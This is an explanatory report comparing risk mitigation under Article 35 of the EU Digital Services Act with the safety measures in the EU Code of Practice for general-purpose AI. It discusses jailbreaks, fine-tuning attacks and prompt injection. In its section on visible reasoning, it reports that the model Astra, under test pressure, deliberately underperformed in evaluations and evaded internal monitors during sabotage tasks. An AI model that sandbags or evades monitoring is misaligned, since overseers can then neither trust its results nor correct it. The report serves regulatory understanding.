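# Risk mitigation under Article 35 of the Digital Services Act and under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

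## Whom do the two sets of rules bind, and against which risks?

Article 35 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online intermediaries, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to reduce the risks their services pose to society. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains similar provisions for companies that provide the most capable AI models. Both texts use "systemic risk" to mean, roughly, a risk to society at large, and "mitigation" to mean a measure that lowers the probability or severity of a harm.

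Article 35 is binding law, enforceable by fines. The chapter ("the Code" below), published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary. It sets out one way for model providers to meet their binding duties under a separate law, the AI Act of 2024.

### Platforms and search engines under the DSA

Under the DSA, online platforms, such as social networks and online marketplaces, store information that their users supply and spread it to the public at the users' request. Much of the DSA applies to small services too, but the duties on systemic risk apply only to services with at least 45 million average monthly active users in the EU. The European Board for Digital Services also expresses this threshold as 10% of the EU's population in its *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). The European Commission and the national supervisors, called Digital Services Coordinators, sit on that board and share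 enforcement.

Under Article 33 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a service that crosses the threshold takes on these duties only if the Commission designates it. The duties start four months after the Commission notifies the provider of that decision. If the service then stays below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year, the Commission ends the designation. This report uses "very large platform" for both what the law calls very large online platforms and what it calls very large online search engines, because the duties discussed here are the same for both.

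Article 34(1) contains four categories of systemic risk that every very large platform has to assess:

- the spread of illegal content through the service;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, freedom of expression, media pluralism, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

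The list is a minimum, since providers must look for "any systemic risks" arising from the design, functioning or use of their service. The DSA does not define the term, as the CMPF, a research centre on media freedom at the European University Institute, points out. Article 34 also does not set how large an effect must be before it counts as systemic. The threshold of 45 million users seems to serve partly as a test of scale, since a harm that runs through a service that large is likely to be a harm to society, or at least the legislators treated it that way.

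Once a platform is designated, its provider enters a yearly cycle of risk assessment, mitigation and audit. The provider must finish the first assessment by the day the duties begin to apply and repeat it at least once a year. It must also assess the risks before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on them. The provider weighs the severity and probability of each risk and examines how its own choices contribute, including its recommender systems (software that decides which items a user sees and in what order), content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising systems and data handling. The assessment must also cover deliberate manipulation of the service by outsiders, and regional or linguistic differences within the EU. The provider keeps the supporting documents for at least three years and gives them to the authorities on request.

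Article 35 then requires the provider to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it found, paying particular attention to how those measures affect fundamental rights. At least once a year, an independent organisation audits the provider's compliance at the provider's expense and gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Article 37 excludes auditors whose fee depends on the result or who sold the provider related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit. If the opinion is "positive with comments" or "negative", the provider has one month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. It may decline a recommendation, but must then justify its decision and describe what it did instead.

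The Commission may fine the provider up to 6% of its total worldwide annual turnover for an intentional or negligent breach, and up to 1% for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's questions.

### Model providers under the AI Act

The AI Act's equivalent threshold depends mainly on what a model can do. A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. A chatbot is one such product, which the Act calls an "AI system", and the model is a component of it. The heavier duties apply only to general-purpose models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk ("systemic-risk models").

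Unlike the DSA, the AI Act defines systemic risk, in Article 3(65). The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, a wording that scholars dispute. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health or security, people's safety or fundamental rights, or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model's provider through the companies that build on the model to the people who use their products.

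Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models. This threshold rises as the best models improve, so on paper a model could meet it one year and fall short of it the next.

Because a relative bar is hard to apply in practice, Article 51 adds a numerical threshold. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations such as additions or multiplications), the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the provider must notify the European Commission under Article 52. Training computation is only a proxy for capability, but a provider can estimate it before the model is finished. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act. It can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the results of capability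 evaluations, the number of users and the tools a model has access to. Audience size is therefore one factor among several in the AI Act, and a model, unlike a platform, can fall under the rules for systemic risk even if it has few users.

The rules bind any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. Firms that only adapt someone else's model usually do not have the full set of duties because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they count as providers only in exceptional cases.

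Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models, which the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), tabulates alongside the lighter duties on all general-purpose models. A provider of a systemic-risk model must:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks;
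- monitor, report and address serious incidents;
- maintain adequate cybersecurity.

These short provisions do not specify which dangers to test for, how much risk is too much or what level of security is adequate. The Code is meant to fill those gaps.

### The risks in the Code

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice's three chapters in a process open to companies and other interested parties. The European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few that provide models with systemic risk.

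In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues organise that chapter into ten commitments, most of which are divided into numbered measures. These follow Article 55 fairly directly. The measures on model evaluation correspond to the duty to evaluate, Commitment 6 on security to the duty of cybersecurity, and Commitment 9 to the duty to report serious incidents. Most of the remaining text elaborates the duty to assess and mitigate. A signatory, meaning a provider that has signed the Code, completes a full process at least before it places a model on the market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds mitigations and begins again. It reports these steps to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models.

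Everything downstream depends on which risks enter that process. Four of them always do. The drafters call these the specified systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** The model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for a malicious actor to design or acquire a weapon.
- **Loss of control.** Humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
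- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers.

Beyond these four, a signatory has to search for other systemic risks under five broad types, which repeat the wording of Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Here the Code comes close to the DSA, since nearly all of the Code's examples would be familiar to a compliance officer at a social network. They include risks to freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health and democratic processes, along with risks from illegal or hateful content and child sexual abuse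 material.

The resemblance is limited, however, because the types are only a starting point. The signatory draws up a list of candidate risks, then analyses their nature and sources to decide which are systemic. Under the essential characteristics in the Code's appendix, which come from the AI Act's definition, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, significant for the EU market and able to spread at scale. A very large platform can't use such a test to exclude any of the four categories in Article 34(1) of the Digital Services Act. It must assess effects on non-discrimination every year, for example, whereas a signatory must consider discrimination as a candidate but can conclude, with reasons, that the risk is not systemic in its model.

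Harmful manipulation is the specified risk closest to those in the DSA, since it overlaps with risks to civic discourse and elections. A biological attack or a large cyber-attack would damage public health or public security, which Article 34(1) also covers, but a platform has to address such events only so far as they stem from the design, functioning or use of its service. Loss of control has no equivalent in the DSA.

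### The legal force of the Code, and who has signed

Signing the Code is voluntary. Samwald and colleagues state in its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act.

The legislation does not support some scholars' view that signatories benefit from a presumption of conformity, which would mean that the authorities must treat a signatory as compliant unless they can show otherwise. Article 55(2) of the AI Act allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard written at the Commission's request) is published, but it attaches the presumption of conformity only to the standards. In July 2026 the legislators removed most of the remaining doubt by writing in recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus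 on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, that codes of practice "have limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law and cannot create a rule, but this one agrees with the operative text.

The same amendment removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a binding form of Commission measure. The Commission must now publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, had already confirmed that this Code is adequate.

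Still, the Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other routes to compliance. A provider that does not sign remains fully bound by Article 55 and, unless it follows a harmonised standard, must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. In practice, that probably means building and defending its own method.

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories to the Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A further company, xAI, had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, one of three. Meta was not on the list. The total overstates the Code's practical reach, because a company can sign without having a systemic-risk model, and such a company currently has no obligations under the Safety and Security chapter. The signatories have a joint taskforce, chaired by the AI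 Office, to keep their application of the Code consistent.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model providers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes that year as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into line.

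The Commission can now demand documents and information from a provider, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures. It can also have a model recalled or restrict its access to the EU market, as the journalist Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

*Article 101* of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. As under the DSA, the breach must be intentional or negligent, and it must be a breach of the AI Act itself or of a request the Commission made under it. Breaking a commitment under the Code is not a listed ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to show that the conduct also infringed the Act. The Commission does take commitments made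 in a code into account when it sets the amount of a fine, but Article 101 does not specify by how much they change the amount or whether they raise or lower it.

The maximum fine for breaching the main duties is half as high for model providers as under the DSA. A model provider that misleads the Commission, however, risks a fine of up to 3%, compared with 1% for a very large platform. One company can be subject to both regimes, as OpenAI is now that the Commission has designated ChatGPT under the DSA.

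## What does Article 35 ask large platforms to do?

Article 35(1) requires the provider to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, tailored to the specific risks it found and with particular regard to fundamental rights. It also lists eleven types of measure, (a) to (k), but the provider's response only "may include" them, "where applicable".

Providers must therefore meet the standard, but they can skip listed measures that do not suit their service and use others that are not on the list. A provider that adopts all eleven listed measures can still breach Article 35 if they are too weak for the risk it found.

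Recital 86 ties effectiveness to the specific risk, so a general media literacy campaign would be a poor response to the sale of counterfeit medicines. Proportionality depends on the provider's economic capacity and on the need to avoid unnecessary restrictions on the use of the service. Presumably the Commission can therefore expect more of Google than of a small company that runs a popular site. The recital does not separately explain "reasonable".

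Article 35 includes the clause on fundamental rights because mitigation measures can also do harm. A filter strict enough to catch nearly all hate speech will also take down posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. Under recital 90, anyone judging whether a measure meets the standard should give special consideration to freedom of expression. Providers should also, where appropriate, design their measures with users, affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, and test their assumptions with the people most affected by the risks and the measures.

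Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, finds the list in Article 35 so general and abstract that it widens the range of possible readings of the article. She is more concerned that the law makes companies mainly responsible for identifying and managing the risks, and that the outcome will favour those companies.

The letters are easier to follow when sorted by the moment at which each mainly acts, though several act at more than one.

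### Before users post

Letter (a) covers the design, features and functioning of the service, including its interface. It is the broadest category, since almost any change to a platform would fit it. A provider might add a prompt to read an article before sharing it, or remove a feature that encourages compulsive use, a risk that recital 83 links to interface design.

Letter (b) covers a platform's terms and conditions, meaning the rules that users accept, and their enforcement. For example, a platform can ban fake accounts or, if it already bans them, put more effort into finding them. Measures under this letter can also restrict lawful material, because a company's terms can forbid more than the law does.

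Letter (j) covers the protection of children through age verification, parental controls, and tools that help minors report abuse or get support. These measures can determine who gets into a service or which parts of it they see. Age checks reduce privacy, for adults too, because the platform has to learn something about everyone who tries to enter. The European Data Protection Board, the EU body responsible for consistent application of the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), gives advice on this in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). It advises platforms to avoid age checks that allow the unambiguous identification of users online. It also advises them not to permanently store a user's age or age range solely on the basis of Article 28, the DSA's general duty to protect minors.

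### While content spreads

Letter (d) covers testing and adapting algorithmic systems, including recommender systems. For example, a provider can change how a recommender system ranks posts so that they no longer rank higher because they tend to provoke angry replies. Recital 94 also suggests measures against biases that lead to discrimination against people in vulnerable situations.

Article 38 requires a very large platform that uses recommender systems to offer at least one version that works without profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The EDPB says the provider should present the versions equally, without nudging users towards profiling, and should stop collecting data to profile a user who has chosen the version without it.

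Letter (e) covers advertising. A provider can limit which advertisements appear, or change where and to whom it shows them. It can also demonetise particular material, and recital 88 gives the example of "discontinuing advertising revenue for specific information". The material stays online, but its publisher loses one reason to produce more of it. Article 39 separately requires a public archive of advertisements, whether or not the provider takes any measure under letter (e).

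Letter (i) covers awareness-raising and interface changes that give users more information, such as a panel that links to an official source. The legislators particularly had disinformation campaigns in mind.

Letter (k), the most detailed entry on the list, covers generated or manipulated images, audio and video that noticeably resemble real people, objects, places or events and falsely appear authentic. The technique does not matter, so a photograph altered by hand counts as much as one generated by an AI model. The provider marks such items prominently wherever its interface shows them and gives users an easy way to indicate them, but letter (k) does not call for their removal.

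### After someone reports content

Letter (c) covers content moderation: how quickly and how well the provider handles notices of illegal content, how fast it removes or blocks that content where appropriate, and what staff and procedures it has. It specifically mentions illegal hate speech and cyber violence. Recital 87 includes a benchmark from a 2016 code of conduct for processing valid notices of illegal hate speech in less than 24 hours. The legislators accept that other kinds of illegal content may need more or less time.

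Under letter (g), a provider can start or adjust its cooperation with trusted flaggers, for instance by holding training sessions with them. Trusted flaggers are recognised bodies whose notices of illegal content the provider must handle first. According to York (2026), in *EFF and ARTICLE 19 Submission to the European Commission on the DSA*, two civil liberties groups submitted comments on the Commission's draft guidelines on trusted flaggers in July 2026.

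Letter (g) also covers the decisions of out-of-court dispute settlement bodies, to which users can take complaints about moderation. These bodies cannot impose a binding settlement, so a provider that commits to carrying out their decisions gives up its freedom to refuse them. The two parts of letter (g) can have opposite effects, since trusted flaggers help to get illegal content taken down and a dispute body may find that a post should be restored.

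### Inside the company and between companies

Letter (f) covers internal processes, resources, testing, documentation and supervision, especially for detecting systemic risk. Users may never notice these measures. For example, a provider might assess new functions more often, or give its risk team access to data previously available only to engineers. Much of the list depends on this letter in practice, because a company cannot adjust a recommender system to address a problem it has not detected.

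Letter (h) covers cooperation with other platforms through codes of conduct and crisis protocols, which are voluntary plans for a joint response to an emergency. Under recital 104, following a code on a subject such as disinformation may count as an appropriate mitigation measure, but taking part does not create a presumption that the platform complies with the DSA. The codes are also voluntary, though refusing the Commission's invitation without a proper explanation can count against a platform.

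### An example: false voting instructions

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), published shortly before that year's elections to the European Parliament, contain recommendations for nearly every stage of an election incident. An example of such an incident is the spread of posts, in the week before a national election, telling people that they can vote by text message or that polling day has moved.

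A platform that starts preparing in that week is late. Depending on its risk assessment, the Commission recommends having the measures in place at least one to six months before the electoral period and keeping them for at least one month after the vote. Sorted by the letters of Article 35(1), the main options are:

| Letter | What the platform could do |
|---|---|
| (a) Design | Prompt users to check a post's accuracy and source before they share it |
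| (b) Terms | Ban networks of fake accounts and the impersonation of candidates, and enforce the ban |
| (c) Moderation | Assign moderators who know the local language and national context |
| (d) Algorithms | Give less prominence to posts that fact-checkers have found false, and to accounts that repeatedly spread disinformation |
| (e) Advertising | Keep the false instructions out of paid advertisements, and stop the posts from earning advertising revenue |
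| (f) Internal processes | Set up an election team and an incident procedure that involves senior managers, and rehearse it |
| (g) Trusted flaggers | Act first on trusted flaggers' notices, where the posts are illegal |
| (h) Cooperation | Exchange warnings through the rapid response system under the industry's disinformation code |
| (i) User information | Show a banner that links to the electoral authority's instructions on how and where to vote |
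| (k) Marking | Label a faked recording of an election official, and keep the label attached when users share it |

Letter (j), on children, has nothing obvious to add here, and a provider can leave it out.

With only a week to go, some of these options are much more useful than others. The platform can put up the banner at once, without anyone having to judge posts first. The banner also reaches people who never see a correction. The platform can make false posts less prominent only after a fact-checker reaches a verdict, which may take a day or two that the platform does not have. Prompts and labels need testing before use. The time each measure takes determines the order in which a platform can use them, but judging how well they work requires evidence.

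The example also shows why measures must be proportionate. A filter that removed every post about how to vote would stop the false instructions but also block posts correcting them. For AI-generated content that is harmful but lawful, the Commission asks platforms to consider in particular how their policies affect political expression, parody and satire.

The European Commission recommends that, after the vote, the platform review how its measures performed. The review should include how quickly the platform responded to flagged content, the reach of the content it acted on, and the number of violations of election policies. The platform should also publish a version of the review.

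### What guidelines under Article 35(3) add

The Commission issued the election guidelines under Article 35(3), which allows it to issue guidelines on particular risks in cooperation with the national Digital Services Coordinators. It can present best practices and recommend measures, but must first hold a public consultation and consider the consequences for fundamental rights. The 2024 consultation drew 77 replies.

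Guidelines of this kind are not binding, so a platform does not breach the DSA merely by choosing a different route. In the 2024 text, the Commission states that the right measures depend on the service and its risks, that its understanding of Article 35 may evolve, and that it may amend or withdraw the document. Griffin still expects such guidance to be influential, for instance by setting expectations about enforcement, and that seems right. A compliance officer will probably start with specific recommendations from the body that issues the fines rather than with a phrase as general as "testing and adapting their algorithmic systems".

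The main addition is therefore detail. The guidelines also extend the list to services that generate content, which the legislators barely considered when they adopted the DSA in 2022. If users can create deceptive content with a platform's AI tools, the Commission recommends that the provider:

- make the output detectable, for example with watermarks;
- base answers about elections on official sources as far as possible, and warn users about errors;
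- test the system with internal teams and outside experts before release, then release it in stages;
- use filters that detect and block prompts that violate its election rules.

The election guidelines appear to be the only ones the Commission has issued under Article 35(3), and it is revising them. In a press release of 10 November 2026, *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*, the Commission points to the rapid development of generative AI and increasingly sophisticated manipulation. The consultation closed on 23 November.

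The draft is more demanding about timing and records, judging by the summary in the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines*. Platforms should test their algorithms for manipulation before every national election and keep a record of changes to their recommender systems during the six months before a vote. They should assess suspicious trends before they go viral, and detect and dismantle networks of coordinated fake activity early. They should also give candidates dedicated channels for reporting threats and impersonation. After an election, they should send a report of their review to the Commission and national authorities within 30 days and publish a version of it.

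### Can the Commission demand action against lawful content?

Many national laws forbid disinformation in some circumstances, but much of it is lawful. Article 35 does not specify whether the Commission can penalise a platform for failing to act against lawful posts.

In *The Digital Services Act's red line*, Martin Husovec, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, argues that the duty to mitigate is narrower than the duty to assess. Under Article 34, a provider has a procedural duty to examine whatever contributes to a systemic risk, including lawful disinformation. Mitigation under Article 35 involves taking action, so the Commission can require only what its legal powers cover. On Husovec's reading, a provider need not act on every risk it finds or treat all risks the same way.

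His argument rests on the principle of legality in Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires any limit on a right such as free expression to have a basis in law. He reads the DSA as leaving parliaments to decide which content is illegal and regulators only to give effect to those decisions. If the Commission used Article 35 to make platforms suppress a category of lawful speech, it would be creating a new content rule without the authority to do so, and taking over a power that the member states had not given the EU. Even a mild, proportionate restriction would be unlawful if the body imposing it had no power to restrict speech.

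Husovec therefore concludes that when a risk comes solely from illegal content, the Commission can demand measures aimed at that content, including removing it or reducing its reach, so long as the Commission respects fundamental rights and the DSA's ban on general monitoring obligations. When lawful content also contributes to the risk, he argues that the Commission can demand only content-neutral measures, which do not depend on what a post means. His examples include tools that give users more control and "circuit breakers", which slow down content when it spreads unusually fast.

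This limit applies only to the Commission, so platforms can still ban lawful disinformation in their own terms. The limit also holds in a crisis. Under Article 36, the Commission can require platforms to respond to a serious threat to public security or public health, but the platforms choose the specific measures. Husovec thinks this mechanism lets the Commission act faster but gives it no additional power. If content-neutral measures fail, he would leave it to parliaments to change the law, using evidence produced under the DSA.

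The boundary is less clear than his argument requires. He counts labelling and fact-checking as content-neutral measures, but a platform attaches a fact-checking label to a post because of the claim in it. He himself accepts that fact-checking restricts someone's expression to some extent.

Article 35 can also be read more broadly, with some support in the text, as covering lawful content as well. Letter (c) refers specifically to illegal content, while letters (b), (d) and (e) do not, though the legislature could have added the same limit to them. Under recital 84, providers should also focus on information that is not illegal but contributes to systemic risks. Husovec can reply that this recital concerns assessment. Recital 88 is harder for him to answer, since it concerns mitigation and includes withdrawing advertising revenue from "specific information", with no requirement that the information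 be illegal. Letter (k) likewise covers deepfakes based on what they depict, whether or not they are lawful. On this reading, the Commission needs no power to create content rules, because the EU legislature has already told platforms to mitigate these risks and the Commission only checks whether they have done enough.

The 2024 guidelines fit the broader reading better. In them, the Commission recommends that platforms demote and demonetise election disinformation and reduce the reach of AI-generated falsehoods about the electoral process, and it does not limit this to illegal content. Husovec's limit concerns what the Commission can demand, so a recommendation does not strictly breach it. But the distinction matters much less if platforms expect the Commission to judge them by its recommendations. *Countering “Lawful but Awful” Disinformation Online* reports as a key finding that the Commission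 relies on soft law (non-binding instruments such as guidelines) to steer platforms.

The draft revision seems to move some way towards Husovec's position. The European Commission describes the draft as "content-neutral" and says it contains no request to delete lawful content. Husovec's test is stricter, since it would also rule out forcing platforms to demote or demonetise lawful posts.

Husovec is probably right about removal, because a general duty to take "effective" measures is a weak legal basis for making a company delete lawful speech. His case is weaker on advertising revenue, where recital 88 comes close to naming the measure. For the false voting instructions, much would depend on national law. In a country that forbids them, the Commission could press for their removal on either reading. Elsewhere, it could still expect official voting information and a properly tested recommender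 system, and the dispute would be over whether the Commission could fine a platform for leaving the false posts at the top of the feed.

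## What safety measures does the Code list for AI models?

Measure 5.1 of the Code, on safety mitigations, is the closest counterpart to the list in Article 35. Safety mitigations are measures that change what a model does or who can use it. The measure contains one obligation that signatories undertake to meet, followed by eight examples that are optional, as are letters (a) to (k) of Article 35.

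The Code requires providers to implement "appropriate" safety mitigations. These must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and suit the way the provider releases and distributes the model.

Adversarial pressure means attempts to defeat a safeguard. A user jailbreaks a model by wording requests so that it gives help it would normally refuse. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model further, often on a small set of examples, until it stops refusing.

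The success rate of a single attempt is a poor measure of robustness, because attackers can try again. If a jailbreak works on average once in 200 attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − (199/200)²⁰⁰, or about 63%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the Astra model in September, includes a test in which the attacker gets a fixed number of attempts and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

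The Code sets no threshold for "sufficiently". The signatory must describe its mitigations and their limitations to the AI Office and explain how the mitigations meet the standard.

The way a provider releases a model determines how much control it keeps. If people can use the model only through the provider's servers, the provider can check each request and close accounts. If they can download the model weights, the numbers the model learned in training, they can run and alter it on their own machines. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its safety framework under the Code, repeats the condition about release strategy almost word for word. Its section on safety mitigations names few measures apart from monitoring, so system cards are better evidence of what the company does.

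### Filtering data, monitoring use and training refusals

A provider filters training data by using software to find and remove unwanted documents before the model learns from them. The Code's example is data containing "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces". A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and it is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached the answer. A model trained on such traces may learn to misrepresent how it reaches its own answers.

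Filtering can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports tests of this using questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to complete statements without a choice of answers. Their general capabilities suffered only slightly. The study also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which changes a trained model so that it fails to produce harmful output. The two performed about equally well, though circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions and filtering held up better on average against one type of automated attack.

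OpenAI routinely filters its training data. For Astra, it mentions filtering to reduce personal information, and it attributes some of the improvement in the model's behaviour to the composition of the training data. A filter for personal information does not remove material about weapons, so two providers that report "data filtering" may have done very different things.

Providers can monitor and filter inputs and outputs while people use the model. They usually do this with a classifier, a separate and often smaller model that scores each request or answer and blocks those above a set threshold. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

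OpenAI runs classifiers on its public products. With Astra, it also began monitoring all external use of the model with tools such as a browser. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the system looks for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by making destructive changes nobody requested. The system can pause or stop the work, and OpenAI accepts that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI considers monitoring after release more useful than testing before it. This is plausible because an influence operation may consist of thousands of messages that each look harmless.

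The Code's next example is changing the model's behaviour, for instance by fine-tuning it to refuse certain requests or to give unhelpful answers. The provider does this after the initial training by rewarding the responses it wants. OpenAI used automated attackers to produce jailbreaks and trained Astra to resist them. It then tested Astra on a fixed set of prompts, half of them from an attacker that was not used in the training. Without that half, a high score might mean only that Astra had learned to recognise familiar attacks.

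OpenAI ran these tests without its classifiers, so the results reflect the model's own refusals. Astra refused more often than earlier OpenAI models, but the comparison is biased in its favor because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat those earlier models. Astra also did better than its predecessors in the test with repeated attempts, which is stronger evidence because the attackers were quite unlike those in its training.

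### Staging access and giving tools to others

The Code suggests that providers stage access to a model by limiting it to vetted users, expanding it based on monitoring of how people use the model, or not publishing the weights "initially". This lets a provider find problems while it can still withdraw the model.

By September 2026, the three leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had each put their most cyber-capable configurations behind separate access tiers, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* by the analyst firm Futurum Group. OpenAI notes that its published results for Astra's hacking abilities reflect one of its tiers, Daybreak Blue, and not the default product.

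Staging also creates a gap in testing. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the research organisation GovAI in October 2026, finds that evaluations have focused on the standard release. They cover programmes for trusted users less consistently, even though these programmes can change a model's biological risk considerably. Vetting makes malicious users less likely, but a mistake in vetting may do more harm if the trusted version has weaker safeguards.

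A provider can offer tools that let other actors do part of the risk mitigation. For example, it might give companies that build on its model a ready-made filter, or give software maintainers a scanner that finds security flaws before attackers do. The scanner doesn't make the model less dangerous, but it makes potential targets harder to damage.

Practice is less settled here than for filters and refusals. OpenAI's card for Astra mentions tools that let parents manage their children's use of ChatGPT. These tools are useful but have little to do with the four risks that the Code always requires signatories to assess.

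### Guarantees, agents and visible reasoning

The European Commission presents the chapter as a set of concrete, state-of-the-art practices. That description suits the remaining three examples only in part.

High-assurance quantitative safety guarantees are still a research aim. Such a guarantee would be a proof that the probability of harm stays below a limit under stated conditions, even for requests that nobody had tested. Test results support a weaker conclusion. If a model passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of requests of that kind, but attackers do not choose their requests at random. To prove a guarantee, researchers would need a precise definition of the harm, a reliable description of the setting in which the model operates and a method of proof that works on very large models. OpenAI warns that the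 absence of observed failures in Astra's alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

The Code also lists techniques for safe "ecosystems of AI agents". An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, for example by browsing, writing code and making purchases. The techniques include:

- model identifications, which would let a website or another agent know what it is dealing with;
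- specialised communication protocols, which could set out how an agent proves that it has permission to act;
- incident monitoring tools.

Companies already monitor their own agents. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), for example, describes a separate check before the company's always-on agents, called dots, take an action. Identifications and protocols for agents seem to be less developed, probably because many companies, including competitors, have to agree on them.

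Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the AI Act has a related weakness. In their view, the Act assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that the law can divide responsibility neatly between the companies involved, and agents make both assumptions less reliable. They find the Code considerably more demanding than the Act on misuse.

Training can also protect agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. OpenAI reports that resistance to such attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so failures fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. An agent that reads thousands of pages would still be exposed if many of them were hostile.

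The last of the eight examples covers emerging methods, such as making a model's reasoning visible and stopping a model from subverting its other safeguards. OpenAI already uses visible reasoning routinely. Its monitors read Astra's chains of thought and, inside the company, can alert staff, who can stop the work.

The method is becoming less dependable. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra deliberately underperformed in evaluations without being detected and sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. The company also stresses that these results come mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that Astra breaks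 safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall.

OpenAI's framework sets out three risk tiers for loss of control, which it calls exploratory, and the middle tier includes the ability to reliably evade chain-of-thought monitoring. This ability can therefore weaken a mitigation and also increase the risk that the mitigation is meant to reduce. Retraining the model is not an easy remedy because, in an example the Code gives, training on cases of undesirable behaviour can make later cases harder to identify.

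### What remains once anyone can download the weights?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) groups the company's safeguards by stage: research, internal use and public release. Grouping the Code's eight examples in a similar way shows how many of them depend on the provider keeping control of the model.

| Safety mitigation | When it acts | If anyone can download the weights | Use in 2026 |
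|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Before training | Largely survives | Routine, for varying purposes |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | During use | Users can leave it out | Routine |
| Training the model to refuse | After initial training | Users can train it away | Routine |
| Staging access | At release | Ends | Routine for the riskiest capabilities |
| Tools for other actors | Mostly after release | Survives if others use the tools | Less settled |
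| Quantitative guarantees | Before release | Lapses if someone alters the model | Research aim |
| Measures for agent ecosystems | During use | Survives only where others enforce it | Monitoring in use, the rest developing |
| Visible reasoning | During testing and use | The provider can no longer watch | In use, but weakening |

Filtering training data is the most durable measure because the model never learns the removed material. Someone who has that material can still train the model on it or paste it into a request. But they must first find it and know that it is correct, and a novice would want the model's help with both.

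Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible in practice, because the provider cannot recall copies from other people's computers. It can, however, correct a faulty classifier on its own servers within hours. The Code's separate duty to protect the weights from theft ends when the provider publishes them, since anyone can then download them.

### An example: help with a biological weapon

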